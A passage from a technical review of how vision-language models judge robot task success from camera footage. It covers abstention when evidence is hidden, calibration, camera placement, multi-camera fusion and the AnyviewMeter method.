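If all five hold, judges should be able to abstain.

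The first premise is well supported by the benchmark's reduced views and by the 65 ambiguous community videos, out of 200, that Chen left out of RoboJev's accuracy figures. RoboJev was right on 126 of the 135 clear videos, or 93.3%. If every ambiguous video has a true outcome that the recording doesn't show, RoboJev's accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 63% to 95.5%. Hidden objects are only one source of ambiguity. Chen also mentions videos that end too soon and brief events that fall between the sampled frames, and unclear instructions may make other videos ambiguous. Another labeller might also have classed different videos as ambiguous.

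The second premise follows from Bayes' rule. Images that are equally likely after a success and after a failure don't change the odds of success, so the judge could have given the same verdict without them.

### Why a probability is not enough

One objection to the third premise is that a separate answer would be redundant, because a judge like RoboJev already returns a probability and could indicate doubt with a value near 0.5.

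If an image is uninformative, a well-calibrated judge should answer with the robot's overall success rate, not 0.5. For a robot that succeeds in 80% of its attempts, that is 0.8. The judge should also answer 0.8 if it has a clear view that leaves moderate doubt. Another camera would help in the first case but might not in the second. This difference matters to a user who can check another camera, but may not matter to one who only needs to rank attempts.

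RoboJev's calibration also worsens on unfamiliar setups. Chen grouped its answers by stated probability and compared those probabilities with the share of attempts in each group that had succeeded. The average gap was 0.032 on the familiar SO-101 arms and 0.148 on unfamiliar setups, where RoboJev often gave probabilities that were too low. A rule such as "treat anything between 0.3 and 0.7 as unclear" would therefore correspond to different success rates in different laboratories.

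Chen's filter for model-labelled training videos may add to the problem. It kept only community videos with an average probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, which removed the videos that could have taught the model to be unsure.

A test of calibration under missing evidence would show a judge the same attempt from worse and worse views and check whether its confidence falls. Liang and colleagues mention two judges that might be suitable: WARP-RM, which predicts a distribution over progress values, and RARM, which discounts uncertain matches with a reference. They know of no study that has tested either one against what the camera shows.

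### What an abstention is worth

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on costs. Let p be the probability of success given everything the judge knows, and let a wrong verdict cost 1 unit and an abstention cost c. The best available verdict is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so abstaining is better when

c < min(p, 1 − p).

When its verdict has probability p = 0.8 of being correct, the judge should abstain if abstaining does less than a fifth as much harm as a wrong verdict. This is almost certainly true if the next step is to look at a second recording that already exists, but it may not be if a person has to go to the robot and look.

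The simplest way to handle an abstention when filtering data is to drop the attempt. Losing attempts matters little when data is plentiful, but tasks that end inside drawers, boxes and cupboards would lose more of them than tasks on an open table. A policy trained on the remaining data would then have fewer examples of tasks that end in enclosed spaces.

Abstentions are harder to handle in reinforcement learning, because training still has to turn them into rewards. If it skips those attempts, the policy isn't penalized for failing out of view. Counting them as failures encourages the policy to keep the result visible, but correct placements in a closed drawer then get no reward. An extra camera avoids this dilemma, and abstentions at least show where one is needed.

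### Would a judge abstain too often?

The fifth premise is the weakest. A judge that answers "I can't tell" whenever a scene is slightly unusual will never give a wrong verdict about a hidden object, but it will be of little use.

No judge signalled a missing view, but none had the option to, so this result reflects the available answers more than the models' abilities. The benchmark therefore can't settle whether the models can tell when a view is inadequate. GPT-6.1 Sol might recognise a useless view quite well if asked. There is some evidence that models notice ambiguity, since the judges in FailBench often mentioned it in their reasoning before resolving it in favour of success.

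The closest existing test is in *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a demonstration of a task, as pictures or written steps, and a single image from another moment. It must estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 100%, or answer "N/A" if the question has no answer. The benchmark has 3,325 such images from 240 recordings. Most of the 14 models tested gave a progress score even when they should have answered "N/A". A small model that Zhang and colleagues trained for this kind of reasoning was much more reliable at answering "N/A" when it should.

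Zhang and colleagues made the unanswerable cases by changing either the demonstration or the image so that the two no longer matched. These cases do not yet test how a model handles missing views. If the demonstration shows a cup and the image shows a bowl, a model can correctly refuse because the bowl is clearly visible. A model that passes might still give an unsupported score when the robot's arm covers the cup.

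The test does show that models can abstain far too often when the answer is available. Intern3.5-VL-38B, an open general-purpose model, was relatively good at spotting unanswerable cases, but it also refused 37.1% of the answerable ones when the demonstration consisted of pictures. It refused 0.5% of answerable cases when the image came from the same viewpoint as the demonstration, and 51.3% when it came from another. The answer was available in both, so the model was treating an unfamiliar angle as missing evidence. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained had the same problem to a lesser degree, refusing 0.1% of answerable cases from the same viewpoint and 11.7% from another.

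Refusals also depended heavily on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to find the nearest step in the demonstration first and then estimate progress from there, Intern3.5-VL-38B's needless refusals dropped from 37.1% to 0.8%. Its average score error rose from 35.2 to 56.6, perhaps partly because it was scoring cases it had previously refused. With written demonstrations, the same instructions raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's needless refusals from zero to 29.4%.

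If most recordings are clear, even a modest rate of needless refusals can account for a large share of all refusals. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attempts are undecidable and a judge correctly refuses 90 of them. If it also refuses 37.1% of the other 900, it refuses about 424 in total, nearly four in five of them needlessly. At 8.5%, the overall rate for the trained model with picture demonstrations, it refuses about 167, just under half of them needlessly.

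The objection therefore justifies measuring abstention, but not forbidding it. A judge that must always answer makes the same mistakes, but they are harder to see. A fair test would report how many undecidable and how many decidable attempts the judge abstains on, and how accurate it is on the rest. RRM-Bench-1K's ratings of each view make such a test possible, although 28 insufficient views are too few for precise results. It is also unclear how a judge should treat a partial view, which may be enough for one part of a task but not another.

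### Moving to a better view

A robot that is still at the scene has another option: it can look again. Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, describe a wheeled robot with a camera on its arm that does this before and after each action. To check whether a cup is on the table, it proceeds as follows:

1. It asks a vision-language model the same question in five different wordings and takes the majority answer.
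2. If the answers are consistent, it asks whether the view is sufficient: whether the object is clearly visible, the spatial relation observable and the view free of serious occlusion.
3. If the answers are inconsistent or the view is insufficient, it asks the model which way to move: left, right, in front, behind, above or closer.
4. It moves, takes a new picture and starts again, up to a fixed number of viewpoints.

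In 100 trials of four household tasks, the robot succeeded 88 times. A comparison system that also used a vision-language model to handle problems, but couldn't seek out better views, succeeded 76 times. Most of the first robot's remaining failures were in the physical handling of objects, while unclear views caused a larger share of the comparison system's failures. This is encouraging, but the two systems differ in other ways, and Oloo and colleagues measured completed tasks rather than correct verdicts. They don't report how often the model was right when it judged a view sufficient.

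The first two steps of the check can fail if a model consistently hallucinates a cup behind the robot's arm. Asking the question in five wordings shows whether the model is sensitive to phrasing, but this model will give five matching answers. The only remaining safeguard is the sufficiency question, which the same model answers.

*INSPECT* (2026) describes a way to learn which movements help settle a claim about an assembly. The system collects moments when an inconclusive view was followed by one that settled the claim, then works out what moved. If the edges of the picture shift along with the centre, the camera moved, and a robot may be able to copy the movement. If only the centre changes, something turned the workpiece. That case still shows what evidence was needed, but not where to put the camera. The system excludes cases in which the assembly itself changed, because the new picture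 then shows a different task state rather than a better view of the old one.

Evaluating such systems also requires judging whether a view shows enough evidence. *LIME* (2026), which covers camera movements in response to spoken or written requests more generally, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide whether a new view reveals what the user asked for. Moving in a plausible direction doesn't count unless the evidence appears. This standard is sensible, but it relies on a vision-language model to recognise sufficient evidence, and the results on the 22 empty views give some reason to check the model's decisions against human ones.

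Looking again is also impossible when the judge has only an existing recording, though it can ask for another camera's footage. Even at the scene, some conditions are hidden from every position the robot can reach. When Oloo and colleagues' robot runs out of viewpoints, it uses the latest majority answer, true or false, even if the model has just labeled the view insufficient. They suggest that future versions could physically change the scene to find out, such as by opening the drawer in the bottle opener example.

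## What fixed and wrist-mounted cameras each show and hide

Some robots can move a camera to find missing evidence, but most judges rely on cameras set up before the attempt. Whether those cameras show the needed evidence depends on the success condition and the point in the attempt. An overhead camera may show only the back of the gripper during a grasp, then give the best view once the arm has moved away.

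### Five success conditions and three cameras

The table compares three cameras on five common success conditions. The entries apply to an open tabletop with a front camera that faces the robot and looks down at about 30 degrees, an overhead camera that points straight down, and a wrist camera that sits behind the fingers and points along them. Other camera positions would change some entries.

| Success condition | Front camera | Overhead camera | Wrist camera |
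|---|---|---|---|
| Object held | Yes, once the object is clear of the table | Weak evidence, because the hand covers the object and a lift barely changes its image | Yes, during the lift, if the object stays between the fingers while the table recedes |
| Object on target | Usually, after the gripper withdraws, but less precise from front to back | Usually, after the gripper withdraws | Briefly, as the gripper backs away |
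| Object inside a container | Only as the object passes the rim, and it may look the same as going behind | Yes, after the gripper withdraws, if the container is open | Briefly, as the gripper backs out of the opening |
| Peg fully inserted | After release, if the camera is close enough | No | Rarely, because the camera looks along the peg |
| Nothing else disturbed | Mostly, by comparing the first and last frames | Mostly, by the same comparison | No |

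A judge rarely needs to see the fingers touch an object to confirm a grasp, because an object that rises with the gripper must be in its grip. The example camera from earlier has an image 640 pixels wide, covers 60 degrees and stands a metre from the object. If it views the scene from the front, lifting a 50 mm cube by 100 mm moves the cube about 50 pixels up the picture. If it views the lift from directly above, the cube only widens from 27.7 to 30.8 pixels. The overhead view becomes more useful if the gripper carries the cube over a barrier, such as the side of a bowl, because the gripper could not have pushed the cube through the barrier.

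The best time to judge a placement is after the gripper has opened and withdrawn. The overhead camera then shows position equally well in both directions across the table. The front camera compresses the front-to-back direction, so moving the cube 10 mm to the side shifts its image by 5.5 pixels, but moving it 10 mm further back shifts it by only 2.8 pixels.

When a robot puts an object into a container, the container's front wall hides the object from the front camera as soon as it is inside. The judge therefore needs the earlier frames instead, as it did with the bottle opener in the drawer. Even those may not be enough, because an object lowered behind a box disappears in much the same way as one lowered into it.

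Peg insertion is the hardest of the five because success depends on a few millimetres along the peg's length. Suppose a vertical peg 20 mm thick sticks out 5 mm too far. From above, the extra height widens its 11-pixel outline by less than a tenth of a pixel. The front camera shows an extra 2.4 pixels of peg, while a camera level with the hole and 30 cm away would show more than nine. Shrinking the front camera's image to 256 pixels wide reduces the 2.4 pixels to about one. The wrist camera is close enough, but while the gripper holds the peg, the peg looks the same at any depth, and only the surface around the hole appears to get closer.

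People seldom tell a robot to leave the rest of the scene undisturbed, but a robot that puts the cup on the plate and knocks over a glass has not done what its owner wanted. A fixed camera is well suited to checking for this, because a difference between its first and last frames usually means that something in the scene has changed. A wrist camera takes the two frames from different places and may never have pointed at the glass.

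These timing differences affect which frames a developer should send. Chen gives RoboJev only the final frame from any extra camera. This suits an overhead camera, because the arm has often moved away by the end. A final wrist frame is useful if the gripper stops above the object, but it may show an empty patch of table if the arm has returned to its starting position.

### The arm in front of a fixed camera

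The arm has to reach the object to grasp it, so it tends to block a fixed camera just when contact happens. An obstacle also hides an area wider than itself. If it is w wide and d from the camera, it hides a strip

wZ/d

wide at distance Z. A forearm 100 mm wide and 70 cm from the camera therefore hides 143 mm at one metre, enough to cover a cube and most of a small plate.

How often the arm hides the object depends on where the camera is placed. When the camera faces the robot, the object is in front of most of the arm, but when it looks over the robot's shoulder, the forearm is between the camera and the object. Readers can therefore learn little about what a recording shows from the label "third-person".

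The blockage usually ends when the arm withdraws, so it does the most harm when the evidence is brief, as when an object slips out of the fingers or passes over a rim. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that reasons in writing about each step of a video. The paper reports three recurring mistakes by this judge and its rivals: missing brief events, misjudging objects in incomplete views, and giving moderate scores to robots that only got close to the goal or lined up with it. A blocked view can contribute to all three because it hides the moments that would show whether the robot finished the task.

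### A wrist camera's own motion

At 10 cm, the same lens gives ten times as many pixels per millimetre as it does at a metre. A 1 mm gap between finger and cube fills 5.5 pixels instead of about half a pixel. But the picture spans only 115 mm, compared with 1.15 m from the fixed position. If the plate is 30 cm away, it stays out of view for most of the gripper's approach, and when the gripper arrives, the cup may cover the part of the plate that matters.

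Motion also looks different from the wrist. If the gripper moves 10 mm sideways above a resting cube, the cube's image shifts by 55 pixels. A table surface 20 cm from the camera shifts by only 28 pixels, so the stationary cube appears to slide across the table. Turning the wrist by one degree shifts the whole image by almost ten pixels.

A firmly held object, by contrast, stays in the same place in the wrist camera's image while the gripper carries it across the room. A judge that treats motion in the image as motion of the object could therefore mistake a resting cube for a moving one, or conclude that a robot carrying a cube has made no progress.

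At release, the cube in the wrist camera's image stops moving with the fingers and starts moving with the table. As the gripper backs away from 10 cm to 20 cm, the cube shrinks from 277 pixels wide to 139. A cube that slips out of the gripper also leaves the fingers and gets smaller. To tell the two apart, the judge has to check whether the cube keeps its position relative to the plate, and both may be visible in only one or two frames.

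The robot's own measurements could resolve much of this confusion. The camera's position can be calculated from the gripper's position and the fixed mounting between them. *WARP-VLA* (2026) describes this calculation for a robot policy, but a judge that receives only images has to infer the camera's motion from the background. The comparisons below do not isolate how often judges confuse camera motion with object motion.

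### Wrist views against external views

Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025) compared camera views in *ROVER*, using 543 videos of 27 tasks in simulated kitchens. They inserted random movements into successful demonstrations, after which the robot either recovered or stopped, so the videos range from nearly perfect attempts to complete failures. Because the simulator records every position, they could calculate true progress and check how well a judge's scores followed it.

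The ROVER paper compares three ways of prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro. TemporalConcat supplies all frames in order. Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles them so that the model can't simply raise its score from one frame to the next. ROVER, the paper's own method, divides the task into subtasks and shows the model at most three frames at a time. All three methods worked best with the wrist view and got worse with fixed cameras to the left and right of the robot, both in scoring progress and in describing individual frames. ROVER outperformed the other two in every view.

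Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the side views did worse because the object or gripper was sometimes hidden. That is plausible, but they also placed these cameras far enough away to show the whole arm, so the objects took up fewer pixels. The test does not separate the effect of occlusion from the effect of smaller objects in the image.

The choice of tasks and the definition of progress may also have favoured the wrist camera. Twelve of the 27 tasks consist of operating a door, drawer, button, tap or knob, where the decisive event happens at the gripper. For each subtask, the main part of the progress calculation is a distance

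y = (1 − β) × (gripper to object) + β × (object to goal),

where β is a weight between 0 and 1 that they set by hand. A wrist camera gives good evidence of the first distance whenever the object is in view. A measure based only on the final position of the object might have favoured the side cameras more.

GVL was unreliable even with the wrist camera, its best view, which all the main results use. Those results include questions such as whether the robot picked up the mug, which a language model answered from GVL's descriptions of the frames. GVL found nearly all the events that happened, but only 20–50% of the events it reported had taken place, depending on the type of task. ROVER was considerably more accurate with the same model and recordings, so many of GVL's errors came from misreading evidence that the wrist camera had captured.

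Real wrist footage gave weaker results. On recordings from a wrist camera on a Sawyer arm, GVL's scores correlated with frame number at −0.038 and ROVER's at 0.432, compared with 0.457 and 0.717 on Bridge, a collection filmed with fixed cameras. With GPT-4o as the model, both methods did better on the Sawyer recordings, at 0.219 and 0.602, but still worse than on Bridge. This does not contradict the simulation result, because the two collections also differ in robot, task and quality, and the sample was only 20 videos from each. Frame number is also only a rough substitute for progress.

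### Adding a hand camera during training

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, tested the wrist camera by training simulated robots and counting how often they succeeded. Their judge is ViCLIP, a model that scores how well a video matches a written description. The method works in four steps:

1. It turns one in every nine attempts into a video, filmed from a randomly chosen camera.
2. ViCLIP scores segments of 64 frames against the description of the task.
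3. A second model learns which states of the simulator tend to appear in high-scoring videos.
4. The robot receives a reward based on this second model, in addition to the task's ordinary reward.

In the standard version, all the cameras are external. Luo and colleagues also tested a variant in which the randomly chosen camera could be one attached to the robot's hand. They trained robots on ten tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, with five training runs per task. The average success rate was 0.54 with external cameras and 0.51 with the hand camera added. With no visual reward, it was 0.44. Five tasks had the same success rate in both setups, and the rates for the other five changed as follows.

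| Task | No visual reward | External cameras | Hand camera added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-wall | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Peg-unplug-side | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Push-back | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Stick-pull | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Shelf-place | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that a hand camera helps when success depends on contact between hand and object, and may distract when the task mainly requires large arm movements. This fits push-back and peg-unplug-side, but stick-pull is harder to explain, since the robot must grasp a stick before it can pull anything with it.

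The individual changes are also too uncertain to support much of a pattern. On push-wall, the standard deviation was 0.49 with external cameras and 0.40 with the hand camera. Those values would result if three of five runs always succeeded with external cameras, four of five always succeeded with the hand camera, and the rest always failed. The apparent gain may therefore come from a single training run.

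### Why the two results are compatible

ROVER's comparison replaced one view with another, while MVR's added a view to a set that already worked. A wrist camera can be better than a distant side camera on its own and still add little to several external cameras. Because MVR films each attempt with only one camera, adding the hand camera also meant fewer external recordings. The judge never received both a hand view and an external view of the same attempt, so it could not use one to fill gaps in the other.

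The two experiments also measured different things. ROVER measured how closely scores follow progress in existing videos, so a misleading view affects its results directly. MVR measured what robots learned, and those robots could also learn from the ordinary reward. MVR's model also combined evidence from many recordings, so one blocked video had limited influence.

Among specially trained judges, Robometer did worse on RRM-Bench-1K's reduced views, which include wrist views. Tu and colleagues, however, report similar scores for fixed and wrist cameras from a judge that receives each camera's position. Neither result shows how Robometer or RoboReward would perform on wrist footage alone.

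### Moving a fixed camera

The position of an external camera can matter as much as the choice between an external and a wrist camera. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot with rewards from just one of four cameras, placed at 90-degree intervals around it. When the task was to sit on a chair, the two side cameras led to average scores of 724 and 659 out of 1,000, compared with 528 and 452 for the other two. They attribute this to the distance between robot and chair, which is easier to see from the side. From there, an error in that distance appears across the picture instead of along the line of sight.

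No camera was best for every task. For running, the camera at 180 degrees scored 875 and the one at 270 degrees scored 568, while for standing, all four scored between 912 and 931. Each result averages only three runs, and many of the spreads for sitting and running were over 100 points, so the ranking of individual cameras could easily change. A camera position chosen by testing one task may work poorly for another.

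The result was more striking on a task with heavy occlusion, where the humanoid had to walk through a dense group of thin poles that hid different parts of its body from different cameras. It averaged 956 points with MVR's visual reward and 602 with only the ordinary reward. But no version used a visual reward from just one camera, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the additional viewpoints rather than from having a visual reward at all.

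Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, tested the effect of camera position on the score itself. They replayed a successful simulated attempt and switched to a random viewpoint every five steps. The robot's progress did not depend on the camera, so a judge that responded only to progress should have given a fairly smooth curve. Their starting point was CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the instruction's embedding e_l and the image's embedding e_o:

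score = (e_l · e_o) / (‖e_l‖ ‖e_o‖).

This score varied sharply with the viewpoint. In a plot of CLIP's embeddings for five tasks from three viewpoints, images from the same viewpoint grouped together even when they showed different tasks. The embeddings therefore reflected the camera position more strongly than what the robot was doing, which may explain the variation in the score.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 500 simulated images. They used one encoder for the scene and another for the viewpoint, and trained the pair by swapping their outputs, or codes, between images. For example, if a decoder receives the scene code from a picture of an open drawer and the viewpoint code from a picture of a button filmed from the left, it should produce the open drawer seen from the left. The training also penalises differences between scene codes for the same moment filmed from different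 places. After training, they discarded the viewpoint encoder and calculated the score from the scene code alone.

The new score tracked the progress of the attempt and stayed steady when the camera switched. Both versions received the same pictures, so the swings in the original model's score came largely from errors in interpreting them. In a separate test, robots trained with the full method reached high success rates on two tasks with the camera in each of three positions.

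This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reduce sensitivity to viewpoint, but it comes only from simulation, and Zhou and colleagues present the switching result as a graph without summary figures. The replayed attempt also succeeded, so a steady, rising score was correct, but a judge that gave a failed attempt the same curve would have looked just as stable. Because CLIP compares a single picture with a sentence, we can't infer from its instability how much a current general-purpose model would vary when given a whole sequence.

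A score should not always stay the same when the viewpoint changes. If one camera shows that a peg is sticking out and another hides it, the two images do not support the same verdict. Training a model to represent them identically encourages it either to ignore the visible gap or to guess at the hidden one. A judge's score should stay stable when a new viewpoint shows the same evidence, but its confidence should drop when the new viewpoint hides the decisive part. Zhou and colleagues' test measures only the first requirement.

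### Policies are sensitive to cameras too

Robot policies also depend on camera position, but a policy's success rate measures something different from a judge's accuracy. Moving a policy's camera can change how the robot acts and where the cup ends up. In a test of a judge, moving the camera changes only the picture of the attempt.

*WARP-VLA* reports that the policy π0.5 kept a high success rate after small displacements of its wrist camera, but that its average success rate fell to 39.2% as the displacement grew. This figure doesn't measure whether a judge would recognise the failures. A policy can fail because it has learned to reach for objects at particular places in the image, even if the new view shows the whole task clearly.

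Policy tests can show what a camera leaves out. *RynnVLA-001* (2025) describes a policy that normally uses a front and a wrist camera. With the front camera covered, the robot could still pick up a target that started within the wrist camera's view, but it did not move at all when the target started outside that view. A judge with only the wrist camera would also have been unable to see that target at the start of the attempt.

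In another test, raising the front camera caused the same policy to fail at putting a pen in a holder. The policy may have failed because the perspective was unfamiliar, not because the images lacked the information it needed. Finding out would require checking whether a person could still guide the pen from the new images.

When the same camera supplies both the policy and the judge, it is easy to confuse the policy's sensitivity to viewpoint with the judge's. If a laboratory moves that camera and the reported success rate drops from 80% to 60%, the robot may have become worse at the task, or the judge may have started rejecting successful attempts. Filming the same attempts from the old and new positions, and having a person check the outcomes, would separate the two effects.

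## Judging from several cameras at once

No single camera suits every success condition, so many laboratories film each attempt with two or three. The judge's developer then has to decide how to combine the recordings into one verdict.

The simplest method, *late fusion*, has the judge score each camera's recording separately, then combines the scores by averaging or majority vote. It works with any single-camera judge, but a detail in one view can't change how the judge interprets another.

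A developer can instead tile the views into one picture, for instance with the front view beside the wrist view. The judge can then compare them without a special input format, but each view has a lower resolution. If three views sit side by side in a picture 640 pixels wide, each gets about 213 pixels, and a 10 mm sideways movement that covered 5.5 pixels at full width covers only 1.8.

With *joint input*, the judge receives all the synchronised views as separate images in one query. Every view can keep its full size, and the model can relate the views to each other before it produces a score, but it has more tokens to process.

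### When an average is worse than one camera

Suppose the cup is on the plate. The judge gives the view from a clear camera 0.9 and the view from a second camera, which the arm blocks, 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.8, late fusion rejects a success that the first camera alone would have confirmed. It would also have rejected the bottle-opener attempt, since Claude Opus 5.5's two scores, 1.00 and 0.04, have a mean of 0.52.

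Averaging does help when each score equals the true progress plus an independent random error of similar size, because the errors partly cancel. If the better camera's error has variance a and the worse camera's has variance b, the variance of the average is

(a + b)/4.

This is smaller than a only if b is less than 3a. The judge would therefore do better to ignore the second camera once its typical error is more than about 1.7 times the first camera's, which can easily happen when its view is blocked.

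The problem remains even if the judge expresses its uncertainty correctly. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and the judge gives the blocked view 0.5, the right probability when the images contain no evidence. Averaging that with the clear view's 0.9 gives 0.7, whereas Bayes' rule would leave the answer at 0.9 because the blocked view adds no evidence.

Multiplying the odds from each view, as Bayes' rule suggests, is justified only if the views provide independent evidence. Two clear views at 0.9 would give combined odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. But if the two cameras stand side by side, the second adds very little, and the probability should stay near 0.9. The right way to combine the scores therefore depends on what each camera shows, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

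Other simple rules also fail. In a majority vote, two blocked cameras can outvote a clear one. Taking the highest score accepts a failure whenever one view makes it look like a success, as when the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws. If the lowest score is used instead, a success is rejected whenever one view is blocked.

Tu and colleagues tested how averaging across cameras affects the original Robometer, using 30 simulated attempts to pick up a cube. With the best of five cameras, its scores reached a correlation of 0.788. Averaging that camera with the worst one cut the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five gave 0.501. The best camera alone did better than either average, but a user would first have to know which camera that was.

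Giving more weight to cameras with a clearer view isn't a reliable fix either. On a simulated peg-insertion task, weighting by visibility gave a correlation of 0.646, while equal weights gave 0.743. One possible reason is that a camera can show the whole peg clearly without showing how deep it is.

### Cameras that agree can both be wrong

Agreement between two cameras is stronger evidence when the judge's errors from each are independent. If the judge is right 80% of the time from each camera and its errors are independent, two matching verdicts are right about 94% of the time. But if the judge errs on the same attempts from both cameras, matching verdicts are still right only 80% of the time. When both views are blocked, the judge may give the same answer twice because it defaults to reporting success. Tu and colleagues note that agreement alone does not establish that either view contains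 the necessary evidence.

A judge can also reach the same wrong verdict from two unobstructed views. Suppose the instruction is "put the cube on the table", and the gripper is holding the cube 10 mm above it. To a front camera looking down at 30 degrees, the cube looks almost the same as if it were resting on the table 17 mm farther back. To an overhead camera, it looks almost the same as if it were resting on the table directly below. Each picture is compatible with success, so the judge might give both views a score of 0.9, and late fusion would accept the attempt.

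But each picture is compatible with success at a different place on the table. If the overhead camera is a metre from the cube and has the same lens as the earlier example camera, those places are almost ten pixels apart in its image. The cube can't rest in both places, so it must be hovering. To work this out, the judge must compare positions across the two views, which averaging or voting on the final scores can't do. It also needs to know, at least roughly, how the cameras are positioned relative to each other.

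### How AnyviewMeter relates two views

Tu and colleagues' judge, AnyviewMeter, gives the model this information. Each task has its own copy, adapted from a version of Robometer with about four billion parameters. Training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. A full training run took about 3.6 hours on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

The first step assigns a *camera ray* to every visual token. An image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes an 8 by 8 grid of tokens, and the ray is the line from the camera through the centre of a token's area and out into the room. If c is the camera's position and d is the ray's direction, with length 1, the ray's *moment* is the cross product

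m = c × d.

The six numbers in d and m describe the whole line without singling out a point on it. This suits a camera, which shows an object's direction but doesn't directly show its distance.

Two rays can then be compared through their reciprocal product:

d₁ · m₂ + m₁ · d₂.

The size of the product equals the shortest distance between the two lines multiplied by the sine of the angle between them. Suppose one camera's ray crosses the table from front to back, and another's crosses it from left to right, 10 mm higher. The lines are at right angles and miss each other by 10 mm, so no point lies on both, and the size of the product, in metres, is 0.01.

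A nonzero value therefore rules out a shared point, but zero doesn't prove there is one, because it means only that the lines meet or are parallel. They may meet inside a solid object or in empty air, or the gripper may block one before the meeting point. Rays from the same camera position always give zero, since they meet at the camera.

The test is also coarse when applied to whole tokens. Each token in the earlier example spanned about 14 cm, so two tokens can show the same cube even though the rays through their centres miss each other by several centimetres. The rays can help the model work out which parts of two pictures might correspond, but to detect a 10 mm gap it still has to rely on finer details within the tokens.

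AnyviewMeter converts each ray into a list of numbers and adds them to the visual token, so that the token carries its viewing direction as well as its content. It also uses the rays in the model's attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on others. Attention compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from another, and AnyviewMeter adds ray terms to both in three of the model's 36 layers. These terms are initially arranged to produce the reciprocal product, but they start with zero weight, so the model begins as ordinary Robometer. Training can then change the terms freely, so the finished model may not apply the geometric test exactly.

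The judge also has to relate frames taken at the same moment. AnyviewMeter arranges them in alternating order: camera A at the first moment, camera B at the first moment, camera A at the second, and so on. In Robometer, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so camera B's frame could use camera A's simultaneous frame, but not the reverse. Tu and colleagues replaced this rule with *synchronous block attention*, which lets all frames from the same moment attend to each other but not to later frames.

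AnyviewMeter places a progress token after each frame to collect the information for the score. A frame can't draw on its own progress token, so any summary it receives from the same moment must come from the other camera. At each moment, the model converts the last camera's progress token into a score in the same way as Robometer. It doesn't average across cameras because that token has already drawn on both views.

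### Four simulated tasks

Tu and colleagues tested AnyviewMeter on picking up a cube, pushing a cube, stacking cubes and inserting a peg from the side. Each task had 600 simulated attempts, of which 420 were for training, 60 for choosing the best version of the model and 120 for testing. The simulator supplied the true progress. One camera stayed in a standard position, while the other varied across 16 positions and lens settings.

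The comparison judge was Robometer, given the same kind of task-specific training but no rays and only one camera at a time. The table gives each method's mean absolute error when the varying camera was farthest to the side.

| Task | Varying camera alone | Average of both cameras | AnyviewMeter with both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
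| Stack cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Averaging helped with pushing and insertion but made picking and stacking slightly worse. AnyviewMeter had the lowest error for all four tasks and all groups of camera positions, 41–69% lower than averaging. It also ordered the moments of an attempt better in 14 of 16 cases, but by smaller margins. In the picking task, for example, rank agreement rose from 0.831 to 0.876.

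These error figures leave out the failed attempts, a fifth of the total in each task, because Tu and colleagues had no progress labels for them. The remaining attempts include some in which the robot made a mistake and recovered. The results show that AnyviewMeter can follow progress closely when the robot eventually succeeds, but not how often it would rate a failed attempt as a success.

### How much the rays contribute

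Because AnyviewMeter differs from averaging in several ways, the overall comparison doesn't show whether the camera rays matter. Tu and colleagues also trained intermediate versions. For the picking task, with the varying camera farthest to the side, the error fell as follows:

- Averaging two separate scores gave 0.101.
- Joint input with Robometer's ordinary attention and no rays gave 0.049.
- Synchronous block attention, still without rays, gave 0.037.
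- Adding the rays gave 0.034.

About 95% of the total reduction therefore came without any camera geometry. Putting both views into one query produced the largest part. The second change also involved twice as many training steps, so the attention pattern may not account for all of its effect.

The results for stacking were less consistent. With rays and ordinary attention, the error was 0.052. Block attention raised it to 0.079, and stopping frames from attending to their own progress tokens lowered it to 0.045. Tu and colleagues credit this last change with making the gain consistent across tasks, and it did reduce the error on all four. But each figure comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much of these differences would recur in a second run.

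A judge trained on two camera views together may get most of the benefit without anyone measuring where the cameras are. It would still need training on the task, because none of these results come from a model that was given a second image without that training.

### Cameras in unfamiliar positions

The rays are more useful when there is only one camera. Tu and colleagues compared single-camera versions with and without rays on the picking task, using the same images and amount of training. The version with rays had a lower error in every group of camera positions. When the test cameras had a narrower field of view than the training cameras, adding rays reduced the error by about 21%, from 0.117 to 0.092. This case suits the method well because narrowing the field of view enlarges objects much as moving the camera closer would, and the rays help distinguish the two.

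The scores also depended less on the camera. For the same moment, their standard deviation across cameras was 0.034–0.048 with rays and 0.041–0.057 without.

The rays helped more with familiar viewpoints than with new ones, reducing the error by 27% for cameras within the range of directions covered in training and by 14–15% for cameras up to 61 degrees outside it. Tu and colleagues had also used footage from some of these outlying directions to choose the best version of each model. Only the cameras with the narrower field of view were not used for this. The evidence for generalisation to new viewpoints is therefore positive but limited to one task and one strictly unseen type of camera.

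### Three tasks on a real arm

Tu and colleagues also recorded a real Franka Panda arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera as it placed a cup on a plate, picked up a cup and stacked two cups. The untrained Robometer, averaged over both cameras, had a mean error of 0.160. Training it on the tasks reduced the error to 0.103, and AnyviewMeter's error was 0.081. The trained Robometer's error was similar with the fixed camera alone (0.104) and the wrist camera alone (0.107), so averaging the two cameras barely helped.

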